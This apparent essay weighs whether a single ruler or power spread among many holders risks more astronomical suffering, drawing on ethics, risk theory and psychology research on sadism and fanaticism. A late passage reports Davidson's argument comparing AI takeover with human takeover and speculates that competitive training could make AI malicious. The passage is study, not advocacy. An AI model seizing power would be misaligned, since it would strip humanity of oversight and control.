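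### Whether pain is cheaper to make than pleasure

In his 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman compares matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy (now known as hedonium) with matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible (dolorium). Knutsson (2017) quotes Shulman's default expectation that, "by symmetry", a joule would produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium.

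Human experience seems to count against this, because our worst pains seem far stronger than our best pleasures. According to Shulman, a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success much more than a single sexual act increases it, so evolution favored making injury feel worse than orgasm feels good. People who design minds from scratch would not have to copy that pattern.

A newer study fits the idea that human emotions lean toward the negative. Scientific Frontline's *New research reveals how dread shapes decision-making* (2026) reports on nearly 14,000 people in a British household survey that ran from 1991 to 2024. Dreading a bad financial outcome affected them much more strongly than looking forward to an equally good one. The finding concerns how human brains respond to money worries, so it has little bearing on what an engineered mind could feel.

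The Center for Reducing Suffering asks why anyone should assume symmetry. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it may also help artificial minds compete, which would give their designers a reason to keep it. Knutsson adds that Shulman leaves out the cost of developing the hardware, which may be lower for pain than for pleasure. He also notes that the most pleasure per joule might come from an enormous number of faint pleasures rather than from the most intense ones.

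Even if Shulman is right, the production ratio is 1 only when both kinds of owner want as much feeling per joule as possible, and probably neither does. Most benign people would rather have friendships, art and wilderness than a galaxy of hedonium. A vengeful owner may want victims who resemble real people and know why they are in pain. If benign owners reached 1 percent of the maximum pleasure and malign owners 10 percent of the maximum pain, the production ratio would be 10, and if the percentages were reversed, it would be 0.1. An estimate of k therefore depends at least as much on what these people would want as on the physics.

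### What "k = 100" can mean without a common unit

The argument so far treats happiness and suffering as quantities in comparable units, but Knutsson doubts that they are. If someone asked whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride, we could call the units "fearons" and "pridons", but we would have no idea how much pride equals one fearon. One proposed unit is the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a subject can notice. Knutsson finds it unclear what this would mean for a fish, let alone for a computer designed to have as many noticeable steps as possible. Such a computer might pass through a huge number of steps without seeming to suffer very badly.

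Ord uses the same problem against weak negative utilitarians. If we measure happiness and suffering by their moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition, so the moral weight is always 1. He thinks the only other common measure is well-being, which leads back to his objection about exchanges that benefit everyone.

Some writers have tried to put happiness and suffering on a common scale. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends "dimensionalism", the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. Benthamite, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers Ord by tying the unit to resources. One unit of happiness is the experience of the happiest brain that can be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering is the worst experience that the same number of particles can produce. This makes sense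 of the claim that one unit matters more than the other, but it also makes pain and pleasure equally efficient by definition. Knutsson criticizes Shulman for a similar move, because if two people disagree about how much hedonium would make up for some dolorium, we can't tell whether they disagree about morality or about what the two would feel like.

The value of k does not depend on the choice of units. If we halve the unit of suffering, a malign owner produces twice as many units, each with half the moral weight, so the product stays the same. To put a number on k, a person only has to judge when a gamble between a wholly benign future and a wholly malign one is worth taking, which they can do without knowing what a unit of suffering is.

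On this reading, "k = 100" is a person's preference, not a measurement of anything in the world. It holds only for the futures that the person had in mind, so it could change if hedonium replaced the human-like civilization. It is also a judgment about extremes that few people have experienced. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* notes that someone might judge such a trade differently at her computer than under torture.

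Because the survey answers vary so much, it is more honest to give a range for k than a single number, and a range is sometimes enough to decide. In the earlier example where a ruler offered both more good and more malice than the many owners, the preference switched from concentration to division at k = 20. Someone who puts k between 50 and 5,000 would choose division, but someone who puts it between 5 and 500 would have to think harder about k or find better evidence about the ruler.

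## Whether certain harm and risked harm should count alike

Suppose, as in the example that introduced the two formulas, that a single ruler would have a 2 percent chance of being malign, while division would certainly leave 1 percent of resources with malign owners whom nobody stops. Ignoring happiness for now, suppose also that a round ten billion galaxies are within reach. Under division, torment fills 100 million of them. Under the single ruler, there is a 98 percent chance that it fills none and a 2 percent chance that it fills all ten billion.

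The formulas multiplied each amount of suffering by its probability, so a 2 percent chance of total malign control counted exactly as much as the certainty of a 2 percent malign share. Some people think a small chance of total catastrophe deserves more weight than the formulas gave it, while others think this of harm that is certain.

### Three ways to choose

Someone who wants to minimize expected suffering would choose division, because the expected suffering under the ruler is 2 percent of ten billion galaxies, or 200 million, twice the 100 million under division. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome, would also choose division, because the ruler's worst outcome is a hundred times worse. But someone who wants to minimize the chance of any astronomical suffering would choose the ruler, under whom that chance is 2 percent rather than 100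 percent.

People who say they want to reduce s-risks could mean reducing either the chance of astronomical suffering or its expected amount. Torment in a hundred million galaxies is clearly astronomical suffering, as is torment in ten billion. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) describes a risk factor as something that makes such an outcome more likely or more severe. Dividing power makes the outcome fifty times as likely as it is under a single ruler, but a hundredth as severe.

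Maximin ignores probability. A person who followed it would accept certain torment in nine billion galaxies to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of torment in all ten billion. It also gives no guidance if divided power has even a slight chance of collapsing into total malign rule, because both options then have the same worst outcome. Minimizing the chance of any astronomical suffering ignores how much suffering there is above the threshold. If careless farming in space were going to cause astronomical suffering anyway, a person with this aim would have no reason to keep sadists out of power.

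### Lexical views still need a rule for risk

People who think no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering might expect their view to settle the matter. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding calls one bad lexically worse than another if some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second. On threshold versions of this view, only sufficiently intense suffering has this priority, so a day of torture is worse than any number of mild headaches.

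The usual objection to lexical views proceeds in small steps. Burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day seems less bad than burning at 490 degrees for ten days, which seems less bad than 480 degrees for a hundred days. After 45 such steps, someone is uncomfortably warm at 50 degrees for 10^45 days, and by the same reasoning this should be worse than the day of burning. Vinding replies that a small change in temperature may make a large difference to how bad the experience feels. He also thinks that lexical views need not involve an abrupt break.

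A person can also treat extreme suffering as lexically worse in practice without accepting lexical priority in theory. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) describes a view on which badness rises so steeply with intensity that one instance of the most extreme suffering would be worse than all the mild suffering the accessible universe could physically hold.

Both the ruler and the many owners could cause the same kind of suffering, so ranking kinds of suffering cannot decide between them. A lexical view must be combined with a way to compare amounts and probabilities. Vinding leans toward comparing expected amounts. He imagines a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10 percent chance of being capable of the worst suffering, and a million larger ones, each with a 51 percent chance. Rounding the probabilities to 0 and 100 percent would favor the larger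 beings, but the expected number of sufferers is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second. The same reasoning favors dividing power over having one ruler. But Vinding doesn't think anyone should rely on such calculations alone, since the probabilities may be badly wrong.

A different rule for risk can reverse this advice. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what people with absolute priorities should do when an act might violate them but is not certain to. Suppose that the priority is never to accept extreme suffering for the sake of happiness, and that every galaxy without torment would be full of happy people.

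Someone with zero tolerance for risk would reject both options, along with almost everything else, since nearly any act has some chance of leading to extreme suffering. Someone with maximal tolerance would reject an option only if the suffering were certain, so they would reject division but could accept the ruler, given enough happiness. Huemer objects that almost nothing is ever certain, so this standard would never affect a real decision. Even under division, it is only nearly certain that some power holders would be malign.

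The remaining possibility is a limit in between, such as 5 percent. This also allows the ruler and rules out division, but it leads to a paradox. Suppose each prospective owner has a 1 percent chance of being malign. Giving a galaxy to any one of them is within the limit, but giving galaxies to six of them is not, because the chance that at least one is malign is then 5.9 percent. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials, where courts using any standard of proof short of certainty will eventually convict someone innocent.

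*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2020) defends lexical priorities against this kind of criticism. Its approach allows people to ignore sufficiently small risks, but a 2 percent chance of losing everything is not small enough to ignore. Comparing expected amounts avoids the paradox, because each gift adds some expected suffering and there is no limit to cross. The drawback is that even a tiny increase in expected extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness.

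### If badness levels off or accelerates

So far, we have assumed that twice as many galaxies of torment are twice as bad. On some views, once enough people are suffering, more victims make the world little or no worse, so a malign minority could do nearly all the harm that anyone can do. On other views, each additional victim makes the world worse by more than the last, so total malign control is more than a hundred times worse than malign control of 1 percent of the galaxies.

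The single ruler is better if malign people would do more than a fiftieth as much harm with 1 percent of resources as with total control.

| How badness grows with the malign share | Certain 1% | 2% chance of everything | Less bad option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops growing at a thousandth of resources | 100 | 2 | Single ruler |
| As the square root of the share | 10 | 2 | Single ruler |
| In proportion, but stops at half of resources | 2 | 2 | Tie |
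| In proportion throughout | 1 | 2 | Division |
| As the square of the share | 0.01 | 2 | Division |

*Average badness of each option, on a scale where a wholly malign future scores 100.*

Badness can level off late and still matter. In the third row, it grows in proportion to the share of the universe in torment until that share reaches half, and leveling off there is enough for a tie.

One advantage of setting an upper limit on badness is that tiny chances of ever larger horrors no longer dominate every decision. But a prisoner suffers just as much however many others there are, and a limit implies that rescuing one does almost no good as long as enough others remain. The limit would presumably also cover suffering on planets that humans will never reach. If there is enough of that, badness is already close to the limit, and it hardly matters what any human ruler or owner does.

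Once happiness counts again, it matters whether people subtract bads from goods before applying a limit or apply separate limits to each. Suppose the best possible future scores +1 and the worst −1, and that 1 percent of resources is enough to reach either limit. Suppose again that every galaxy without torment is happy, and that one happy galaxy offsets one in torment. Someone who subtracts first would take the bad 1 percent of a divided universe from the good 99 percent, which leaves far more than enough for a score of +1. Someone who applies separate limits would give the good part +1 and the bad part −1, for a total of 0. Under either method, the single ruler has a 98 percent chance of +1 and a 2 percent chance of −1, an average of 0.96. The first person would therefore narrowly prefer division, while the second would strongly prefer the ruler.

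*Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay that warned about executed threats, sorts moral views along these lines. It assumes that threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, which would have a similar effect to a small malign share. If value has an upper limit and goods and bads are summed jointly, a mostly great future is likely unless bads weigh heavily. If they are summed separately and value also has a lower limit, the future will probably reach both limits, and its net value will be zero at best. It will probably be worse than nothing if the lower limit is much further from zero than the upper one, or if there is no lower limit. Without an upper limit, a mostly great future is uncertain even if bads don't weigh heavily, and unlikely if they do.

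*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example of accelerating badness from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One environmental problem will certainly kill 200 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would deal with the second problem first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

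Rheinberger and Treich compare this with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must choose among four planes. One has a defect, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately. But if they fly together, they will either all survive or all die, so hardly anyone will be left to grieve.

In both cases, the effect on survivors makes the difference. A country that loses most of its people may collapse, while a family that dies together leaves no mourners within it. Separate galaxies are less connected, and torment in one need not make torment in another worse. The best reason to think that total malign control is disproportionately bad is that nobody would be left to rescue the victims. But if rescue is possible under division, the malign owners will do less harm than they intend. The formula for division already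 reflects this through a lower e, so including rescue in the badness of total control as well would count it twice.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Someone may think that badness is proportional and still dislike gambling with it. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility for such people. It starts from the worst possible outcome and adds the chance of doing better. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

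Value of gamble = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is lower than p, the person is risk-avoidant and gives the better outcome less weight than its probability.

Let a universe without torment be worth 0, one that is 1 percent malign −1, and one that is wholly malign −100. The ordinary expected value of the single ruler is −100 + 0.98 × 100 = −2. For a person whose r squares the probability, 0.98 becomes 0.9604 and the value falls to −3.96, which makes the ruler about four times as bad as division rather than twice.

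Risk avoidance can also break a tie that the exchange rate could not. If a lottery picks the ruler, so that the chance of a malign ruler is also 1 percent, both options have an expected value of −1 however much someone cares about suffering. The person who squares probabilities scores the lottery at −1.99 and prefers division. They would accept a ruler only if the chance of malice were below about 0.5 percent, half the malign share. In the original example, only someone with an unusual taste for risk would prefer the ruler. Even a person whose r takes the square root of the probability would score the ruler at −1.005, slightly worse than division.

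Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes this wish to avoid the worst from a dislike of actions that may do no good or even cause harm, and from ambiguity aversion, which is extra caution when the probabilities are uncertain. Ambiguity aversion probably counts against the single ruler too, because the character of one unknown future ruler is much harder to predict than the number of malign people in a large population, which a good survey could estimate. If the 2 percent could be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, a very ambiguity-averse person would plan for 10.

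Buchak's theory permits risk avoidance but doesn't require it. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, however, she argues that moral decisions on behalf of others require a high degree of it by default, especially when they mainly affect future people.

The most serious objection is that this caution may lead to human extinction. Suppose the future has a 70 percent chance of being wholly benign, worth +1, and a 30 percent chance of being wholly malign, worth −1. Its expected value is 0.4. A person who squares probabilities scores it at −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02 and would rather have an empty universe. Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* shows that risk-averse decision theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. Many readers will take this as proof that something in the argument is wrong, though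 Pettigrew does not take a side. Someone who already thinks suffering outweighs happiness may find the result less shocking, but here it follows from the attitude to risk alone, with an exchange rate of 1 between happiness and suffering.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. They also point out that our choices now affect which people will exist, so there is no fixed group of future people whose attitudes we could respect.

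The attitudes of people alive today don't clearly support caution either. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies in which participants made choices about risks to other people's lives. Participants were averse to catastrophe in three, gave mixed results in three, and in the other 13 tended to accept a chance of many deaths rather than a more predictable loss. Wording can change these choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants preferred saving 200 out of 600 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 percent preferred the gamble. Most of the studies involved fewer than a thousand hypothetical deaths and none of the 19 concerned torture, so they are weak evidence about torment on the scale of galaxies, but they make it hard to claim that most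 people would insist on avoiding the worst case.

Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…*, argues that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic. One reason for this view is that risk aversion can lead a decision-maker to accept more expected victims in return for a more predictable total, while each potential victim only wants their own chance of torment to be as low as possible. In the 2-against-1 example, however, division has both the lower expected total and the more predictable one, so a risk-averse person and a risk-neutral person would both prefer it.

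### What the victims could complain of

If power is divided among many holders, some people are certain to become victims. They might object that a single ruler would almost certainly have spared them, and that it is wrong to sacrifice them for the safety of the rest.

Such complaints matter in contractualism, a moral theory associated mainly with T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is right if it can be justified to every individual. Contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against each option, without adding complaints together, and choose the option where that complaint is weakest. They would save one person's life rather than spare any number of others a headache.

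In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) uses a case from Johann Frick to explain how contractualists can treat risk. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine will save them all but paralyze one leg in each child. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick judges complaints ex ante, by each child's prospects before anyone knows the results, and so prefers the risky vaccine, which is in every child's interest. Ex post contractualists judge the complaints people will have afterward. With the risky vaccine, about a thousand children will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg.

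Suppose malign owners or a malign ruler would torment people who are alive now, in proportion to the resources they hold. If nobody can tell who the victims would be, each person has a 1 percent chance of torment under division and a 2 percent chance under the ruler. Division is therefore better ex ante for all eight billion people, including the 80 million who end up as its victims. A defender of division could tell those victims, in Rüger's words, "we did what was in your own best interest."

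An ex post contractualist could reach the opposite conclusion. If power is divided, someone will certainly have a complaint about torment, whereas with a single ruler there is a 98 percent chance that nobody will. If complaints count for less when they are unlikely to arise, the single ruler is preferable. A malign ruler would have a hundred times as many victims, but contractualists who refuse to add up complaints cannot take that number into account.

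Frick's approach also favors the ruler if everyone knows who the victims would be. For example, the malign owners might be fanatics who hate one minority of 80 million people. Division would make torment certain for each member of this minority, while the ruler would expose them and everyone else to a 2 percent risk. The strongest complaint would then be against division, even though its expected number of victims is still half the ruler's.

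Rüger argues that learning the victims' names should not make such a difference. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages, each in a glass box. One box has ordinary glass, and the other 25 have thicker glass. The villain will shoot either into the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or into the other 25, where the glass would stop the bullets but the hostages would be left disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires sparing her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in it, and a small risk of death is a better prospect than near-certain disfigurement. On Frick's view, the villain may then kill whoever is inside. Rüger finds it absurd that Zeta's life should depend on whether the glass is transparent.

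Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. This gives weight to the people certain to be harmed if power is divided and to the billions who would live under a single ruler who might be malign. The proposal leaves the weights unspecified, and the choice between one ruler and many power holders depends on them.

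Knutsson asks whether the people at risk have consented and who stands to gain. He thinks it especially wrong to risk someone's extreme suffering for another person's pure benefit, meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. Saving a stranger from chronic pain may justify the slight risk to pedestrians of speeding to the hospital, but making someone's pleasure more intense does not. If the purpose of settling the stars is to create extra happy lives, his view counts against both options, and most heavily against rulers who seize power for their own enjoyment, since they decide on the risk, keep the benefit and leave the danger to others.

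Most victims of a malign future are probably not alive today. They would be new minds created to be tormented, so they would not have existed beforehand to face any odds or consent to anything. They could not complain that another choice would have given them a better life, because without the malign owner they would never have existed. They could still complain that someone created them for a life of torment. The ex ante case for division relies on a fixed group of people whose chances are 1 or 2 percent, so it does not apply to these victims in its original form. The remaining options are to compare the expected number of such victims, which favors division, or the probability that there will be any, which favors the single ruler.

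## How common malice is in the population and among those who seize power

The examples so far have used made-up values for the malign share, m, and for s, the chance that a single ruler is malign. Better values are hard to find, because nobody has measured how many people would use a galaxy to torture others, and nobody has ever ruled the whole world. The nearest evidence comes from personality tests, a few laboratory experiments, opinion surveys and the lives of dictators. If the ruler were chosen by lottery, s would equal m, so an estimate of s can start from m and then adjust for how people actually gain power.

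### Four traits, only one of which is a wish to hurt

Psychologists who study malice usually measure four "dark" traits. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness, impulsiveness and antisocial behavior. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

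Of the four traits, only sadism includes a wish for anyone to suffer. A psychopath who owned a galaxy might not care what happened to the beings in it, but that would make him indifferent rather than malign. A Machiavellian would hurt people only when it benefited him. Narcissists are harder to classify, because some of them want revenge for any slight, and vengefulness is one of the motives that make a power holder malign.

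Figures for the other three traits are still relevant because the traits tend to occur together. For example, a person who scores high on psychopathy is more likely than average to score high on sadism. The psychologist Morten Moshagen and his colleagues attribute this pattern to the Dark Factor, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, or even to harm them for its own sake.

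### What tests find in the general population

The best data are on psychopathy. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 7.9 percent. The rate was higher among men than among women. In samples of managers, executives and other professionals, it was 12.9 percent.

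These figures depend heavily on the test. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which many specialists treat as the standard, gave a rate of only 1.2 percent. Its 20 items cover both a cold, manipulative character and an impulsive, aimless way of life, and critics say it gives too much weight to crime. Other tests rely on questionnaires and classify many more people as psychopaths. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022) notes that published rates for some groups reach 12 or even 21 percent.

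Estimates of narcissism vary just as much with the definition. Trull and colleagues (2010) used a survey of 43,093 Americans to estimate the rate of narcissistic personality disorder. They found a rate of 6.2 percent if at least one symptom had to cause problems in a person's life, but about 1 percent if every symptom counted toward the diagnosis had to cause problems. The stricter rule makes sense for a clinic, but it excludes narcissists who are content with themselves, and they may be the more dangerous rulers.

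The largest body of evidence on sadism comes from a 16-item questionnaire on the Dark Factor, completed by more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Moshagen and his colleagues published the answers in 2024. About 10 percent of respondents agreed, and another 6.4 percent strongly agreed, that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant joining them in hell. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two. Nearly 12 percent denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

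Some of these people were surely joking or clicking at random. In many surveys, around 4 percent of respondents agree to almost anything, which could account for more than half of the 6.4 percent. Other respondents will have denied a wish they were ashamed of. The item also refers to "some people", so a respondent who was thinking of a violent stepfather has told us little about what they would do to strangers.

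Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving people a chance to do harm. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) offered volunteers a choice of unpleasant jobs, such as cleaning toilets, holding a hand in ice water and killing bugs. Those who chose to kill bugs dropped live ones, with names such as Muffin, into a machine that made a crunching sound, though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Just over a quarter chose this job, and on average they had the highest sadism scores. In a second experiment, volunteers could blast loud noise at an opponent who never blasted them. When they had to do a tedious task first, only those with high sadism scores were willing to do it for the chance to blast the opponent.

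Sadism scores predict behavior, and some people will accept a small inconvenience to hurt someone who has done nothing to them. But the inconvenience and the harm in these studies were both tiny, and choosing to crush a bug rather than scrub a toilet doesn't show that a person would be willing to torture someone.

### From a test score to a galaxy

Suppose that one person in a thousand would use a galaxy to make others suffer, and that all of these people score in the top 3 percent on the Dark Factor questionnaire. Even then, 29 out of every 30 high scorers would not be malign. They might be bullies, cheats or terrible bosses, but they would probably use a galaxy for their own luxury rather than to make others suffer.

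One reason to expect a gap like this is that ordinary sadists seem to enjoy watching a particular victim suffer, and it is an open question whether they would want suffering they could never see. Keeping a thousand victims within reach would be monstrous, but it would require only one building, not the resources of a hundred billion stars. In the model, a malign actor who holds 1 percent of resources uses all of it for torment. Someone who used a millionth of his share for torment and the rest for pleasure would add only a millionth of that share to m.

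*Reimagining Malevolence* (Diao, 2024) points out that the tests also identify those who do the most visible harm, who may not do the most harm overall. Very violent people tend to end up in prison or dead. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) similarly says that someone who is cruel and manipulative but has good self-control is probably more dangerous than someone who is also impulsive, though the impulsive person scores higher on the Psychopathy Checklist. A careful, intelligent sadist would also have no reason to see a therapist or answer a questionnaire truthfully.

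The prevalence figures are too high because most high scorers would not do what is defined as malign in the model, but the tests also miss some people who would. For a whole population, the overcount is probably much the larger error, since the tests would have to miss most malign people to offset a factor of 30. The missed cases matter more for rulers, because anyone who reaches the top has had to avoid looking dangerous to the people who could have stopped them.

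### Whether malice helps people gain power

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people, those with very high levels of some dark traits, rise to power disproportionately often. Such people want power more than others do, and narcissists and Machiavellians in particular tend to be obsessed with it. They may also be better at getting it, because in a revolution or a collapsing state, someone who hesitates to betray a friend or order a murder is at a considerable disadvantage against someone who doesn't.

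Althaus and Baumann's main cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture, according to a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. After the attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire. The executions were filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler had the film shown again and again. Althaus and Baumann also list other rulers, including Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Nicolae Ceaușescu, François Duvalier and the first two Kims of North Korea.

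Some of these stories are better supported than others. Many historians consider Chang and Halliday's book one-sided, and Speer had good reason to distance himself from Hitler after the war. But the evidence against Stalin is enough to show that a man who took a personal interest in torture could rule one of the largest countries in the world until he died.

We can't estimate s from a list of cruel dictators unless we also know how many dictators there were. If 200 people ruled as dictators in the twentieth century and ten of them were malign, the rate would be 5 percent, which is close to the rate of psychopathy in the general population. Althaus and Baumann name some milder autocrats, including Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius. They also admit that historians probably look harder for signs of malice in leaders who caused great harm. A fair test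 would take every ruler who seized power in some period and have experts rate their characters without knowing how their reigns turned out, but it is hard to see how anyone could rate Hitler that way.

Workplaces offer a larger and less biased sample. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples to test separately whether people with psychopathic tendencies become leaders and whether they lead well. People with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective in the role. Iowa State University (2018), where Credé worked, presented the results as a correction to headlines claiming that one chief executive in five is a psychopath. Landay and Harms add that the tendency to become leaders appeared among men, while women with the same traits received worse ratings as leaders. They conclude that organizations do not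 screen out psychopathic men at all.

Results for narcissism are similar. Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found in *Narcissism and Leadership* that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but no better or worse at leading. Extraversion explained why they were more likely to become leaders. People may prefer to follow someone outgoing, and so sometimes choose a narcissist.

On the face of it, the workplace data contradict Althaus and Baumann. If malice gives people only a slight advantage, s should be only slightly above m. But this reasoning fails at the very top. A slight tendency makes little difference to who becomes a shift supervisor, since about one worker in ten might do that, but it makes a large difference to who comes first out of eight billion. (In the same way, a country whose people are on average an inch taller than their neighbors will have many times as many seven-footers.)

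As a rough calculation, suppose that malice and success in gaining power both follow bell curves across humanity, with a correlation of 0.1, which psychologists would call weak. Suppose also that the most malicious 1 percent of people count as malign. About 2 percent of people in the top 1 percent for gaining power would then be malign, but the person most successful at gaining power in the whole world would have a 4.5 percent chance of being malign. With a correlation of 0.3, that chance would be about 34 percent.

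The calculation extrapolates a pattern from ordinary offices far beyond the data, and the pattern may not hold. Landay and Harms found signs that moderate psychopathic tendencies suit a leader best, since boldness helps with hard decisions while recklessness and nastiness drive people away. If that is also true of gaining power, the most extreme people would drop out before they reached the top. But the correlation could easily be higher among people competing to overthrow a government than among people competing for promotion, because a coup isn't constrained by a personnel department or the law as a company is.

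Politicians fall somewhere in between. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) gave a short Dark Factor questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than German students in other research. That is a large gap for a stable democracy, especially as politicians have more reason than students to give flattering answers. But the comparison is only suggestive, because students are younger and differ from politicians in many other ways.

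### Willingness to take over the world

People who win absolute power are selected for wanting it as well as for succeeding. Most people have no wish to rule the world and would balk at what it takes. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made this point in his 2025 rough notes, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, arguing that the people most likely to seize power are worse than average and often show dark traits.

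If 1 percent of people are malign, and a malign person is ten times as likely as anyone else to attempt a takeover given the opportunity, about 9 percent of those who attempt one will be malign. If malign people were only three times as likely to try, the figure would be 3 percent. If ruthlessness also makes an attempt more likely to succeed, s rises further.

Most of the rest would be greedy, vain or convinced that they know best. Readers of Althaus's later essay on ideology brought up Genghis Khan, whose armies killed enormous numbers of people for the sake of conquest. The reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and might even agree to a compromise once the conquest was over. In the model, many of the worst people in history count as indifferent, since they would stop hurting people once they no longer gained from it. So s is well below the chance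 that a usurper is a bad person in the everyday sense, which must be very high.

Davidson mainly asked whether an AI that took over would be worse than a human who did. He thought an AI of roughly human ability would probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers choose what to reward in an AI and can watch it closely. Current models already seemed to him more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

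An AI that seizes power is not a typical AI, since the takeover shows that its developers failed to give it the character they wanted. Davidson accepted that this counts heavily against the AI, but he was moderately hopeful that such an AI would still have broadly nice values alongside a desire for power. The same kind of selection counts against a human who seizes power. Davidson tentatively concluded that human takeover could plausibly be worse.

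For people who care most about suffering, malice matters more than niceness in this comparison. An AI indifferent to human welfare might fill space with machinery and destroy everything of value without deliberately tormenting anyone, while a vengeful human is more likely to want victims. But an AI could also be malicious. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved because they sometimes helped those who had them, so training that pits AI systems against each other could favor something similar. We can't estimate how likely that is from surveys of human personality, and the estimates of s below are for human rulers only.

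### Hatred that comes from belief

Someone can want others to suffer without being cruel by temperament. A person who believes that heretics or traitors deserve torment may take no pleasure in their suffering, and may be kind to everyone else. If such people are common, m could be much larger than we would estimate from the rate of sadism.

There is some historical reason to take fanatics seriously. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatical ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass violence since 1800. The essay attributes 69 percent of deaths from such violence to fanatical actors, though it describes many of its classifications as uncertain. Most of this violence was killing rather than torture, but Stalin's police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to imaginary treason, and the Islamic State filmed its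 members burning prisoners alive and proudly distributed the films.

The essay estimates that between 500 million and a billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. It adds up rough figures for religious extremists, violent nationalists and committed revolutionary communists, then allows for overlap. It measures fanaticism mainly by how many people support ideological violence in surveys. For example, about 350 million Muslims in the countries surveyed support the death penalty for leaving Islam, and by extrapolation roughly 100 million African Christians think violence against civilians in defense of their religion is at least sometimes justified.

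This estimate is a poor measure of m, because supporting an execution is very different from wanting endless torture. Many people who tell a pollster that violence is justified would also never take part in it. The estimate is mainly useful for showing how many people hold beliefs that a leader could turn into something worse.

In a more direct survey, researchers asked 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment that never ends, and kept only the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They counted people who agreed that a hell should be created and who said, in answer to two separate questions, that such punishment should last forever and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met all three conditions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent did. When the question was whether they would create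 such a system themselves, the figures were 7 to 11 percent in the first three countries and 16 to 23 percent in the other three.

If these answers were sincere, m would be around 10 or 20 percent, and nearly everything written about malign minorities would have to assume a much higher number. But there are good reasons to doubt the answers. Almost two-thirds of the participants had to be excluded, and many of the rest contradicted themselves between questions. People who take online surveys for money hurry, and a question about eternal torment is so far from daily life that their answers have no consequences for them. Even most believers in hell hold that judgment belongs to God and would regard building a hell as blasphemy.

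But people who wanted hell to exist also tended to score higher on sadism, with a correlation of 0.25, and on several questions about fanaticism, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.37, so the answers aren't pure noise. This only partly answers the doubts, because careless respondents may agree with everything, which can also produce correlations. The correlation with sadism is modest, which suggests that a sadism test would miss many people who wish for endless punishment.

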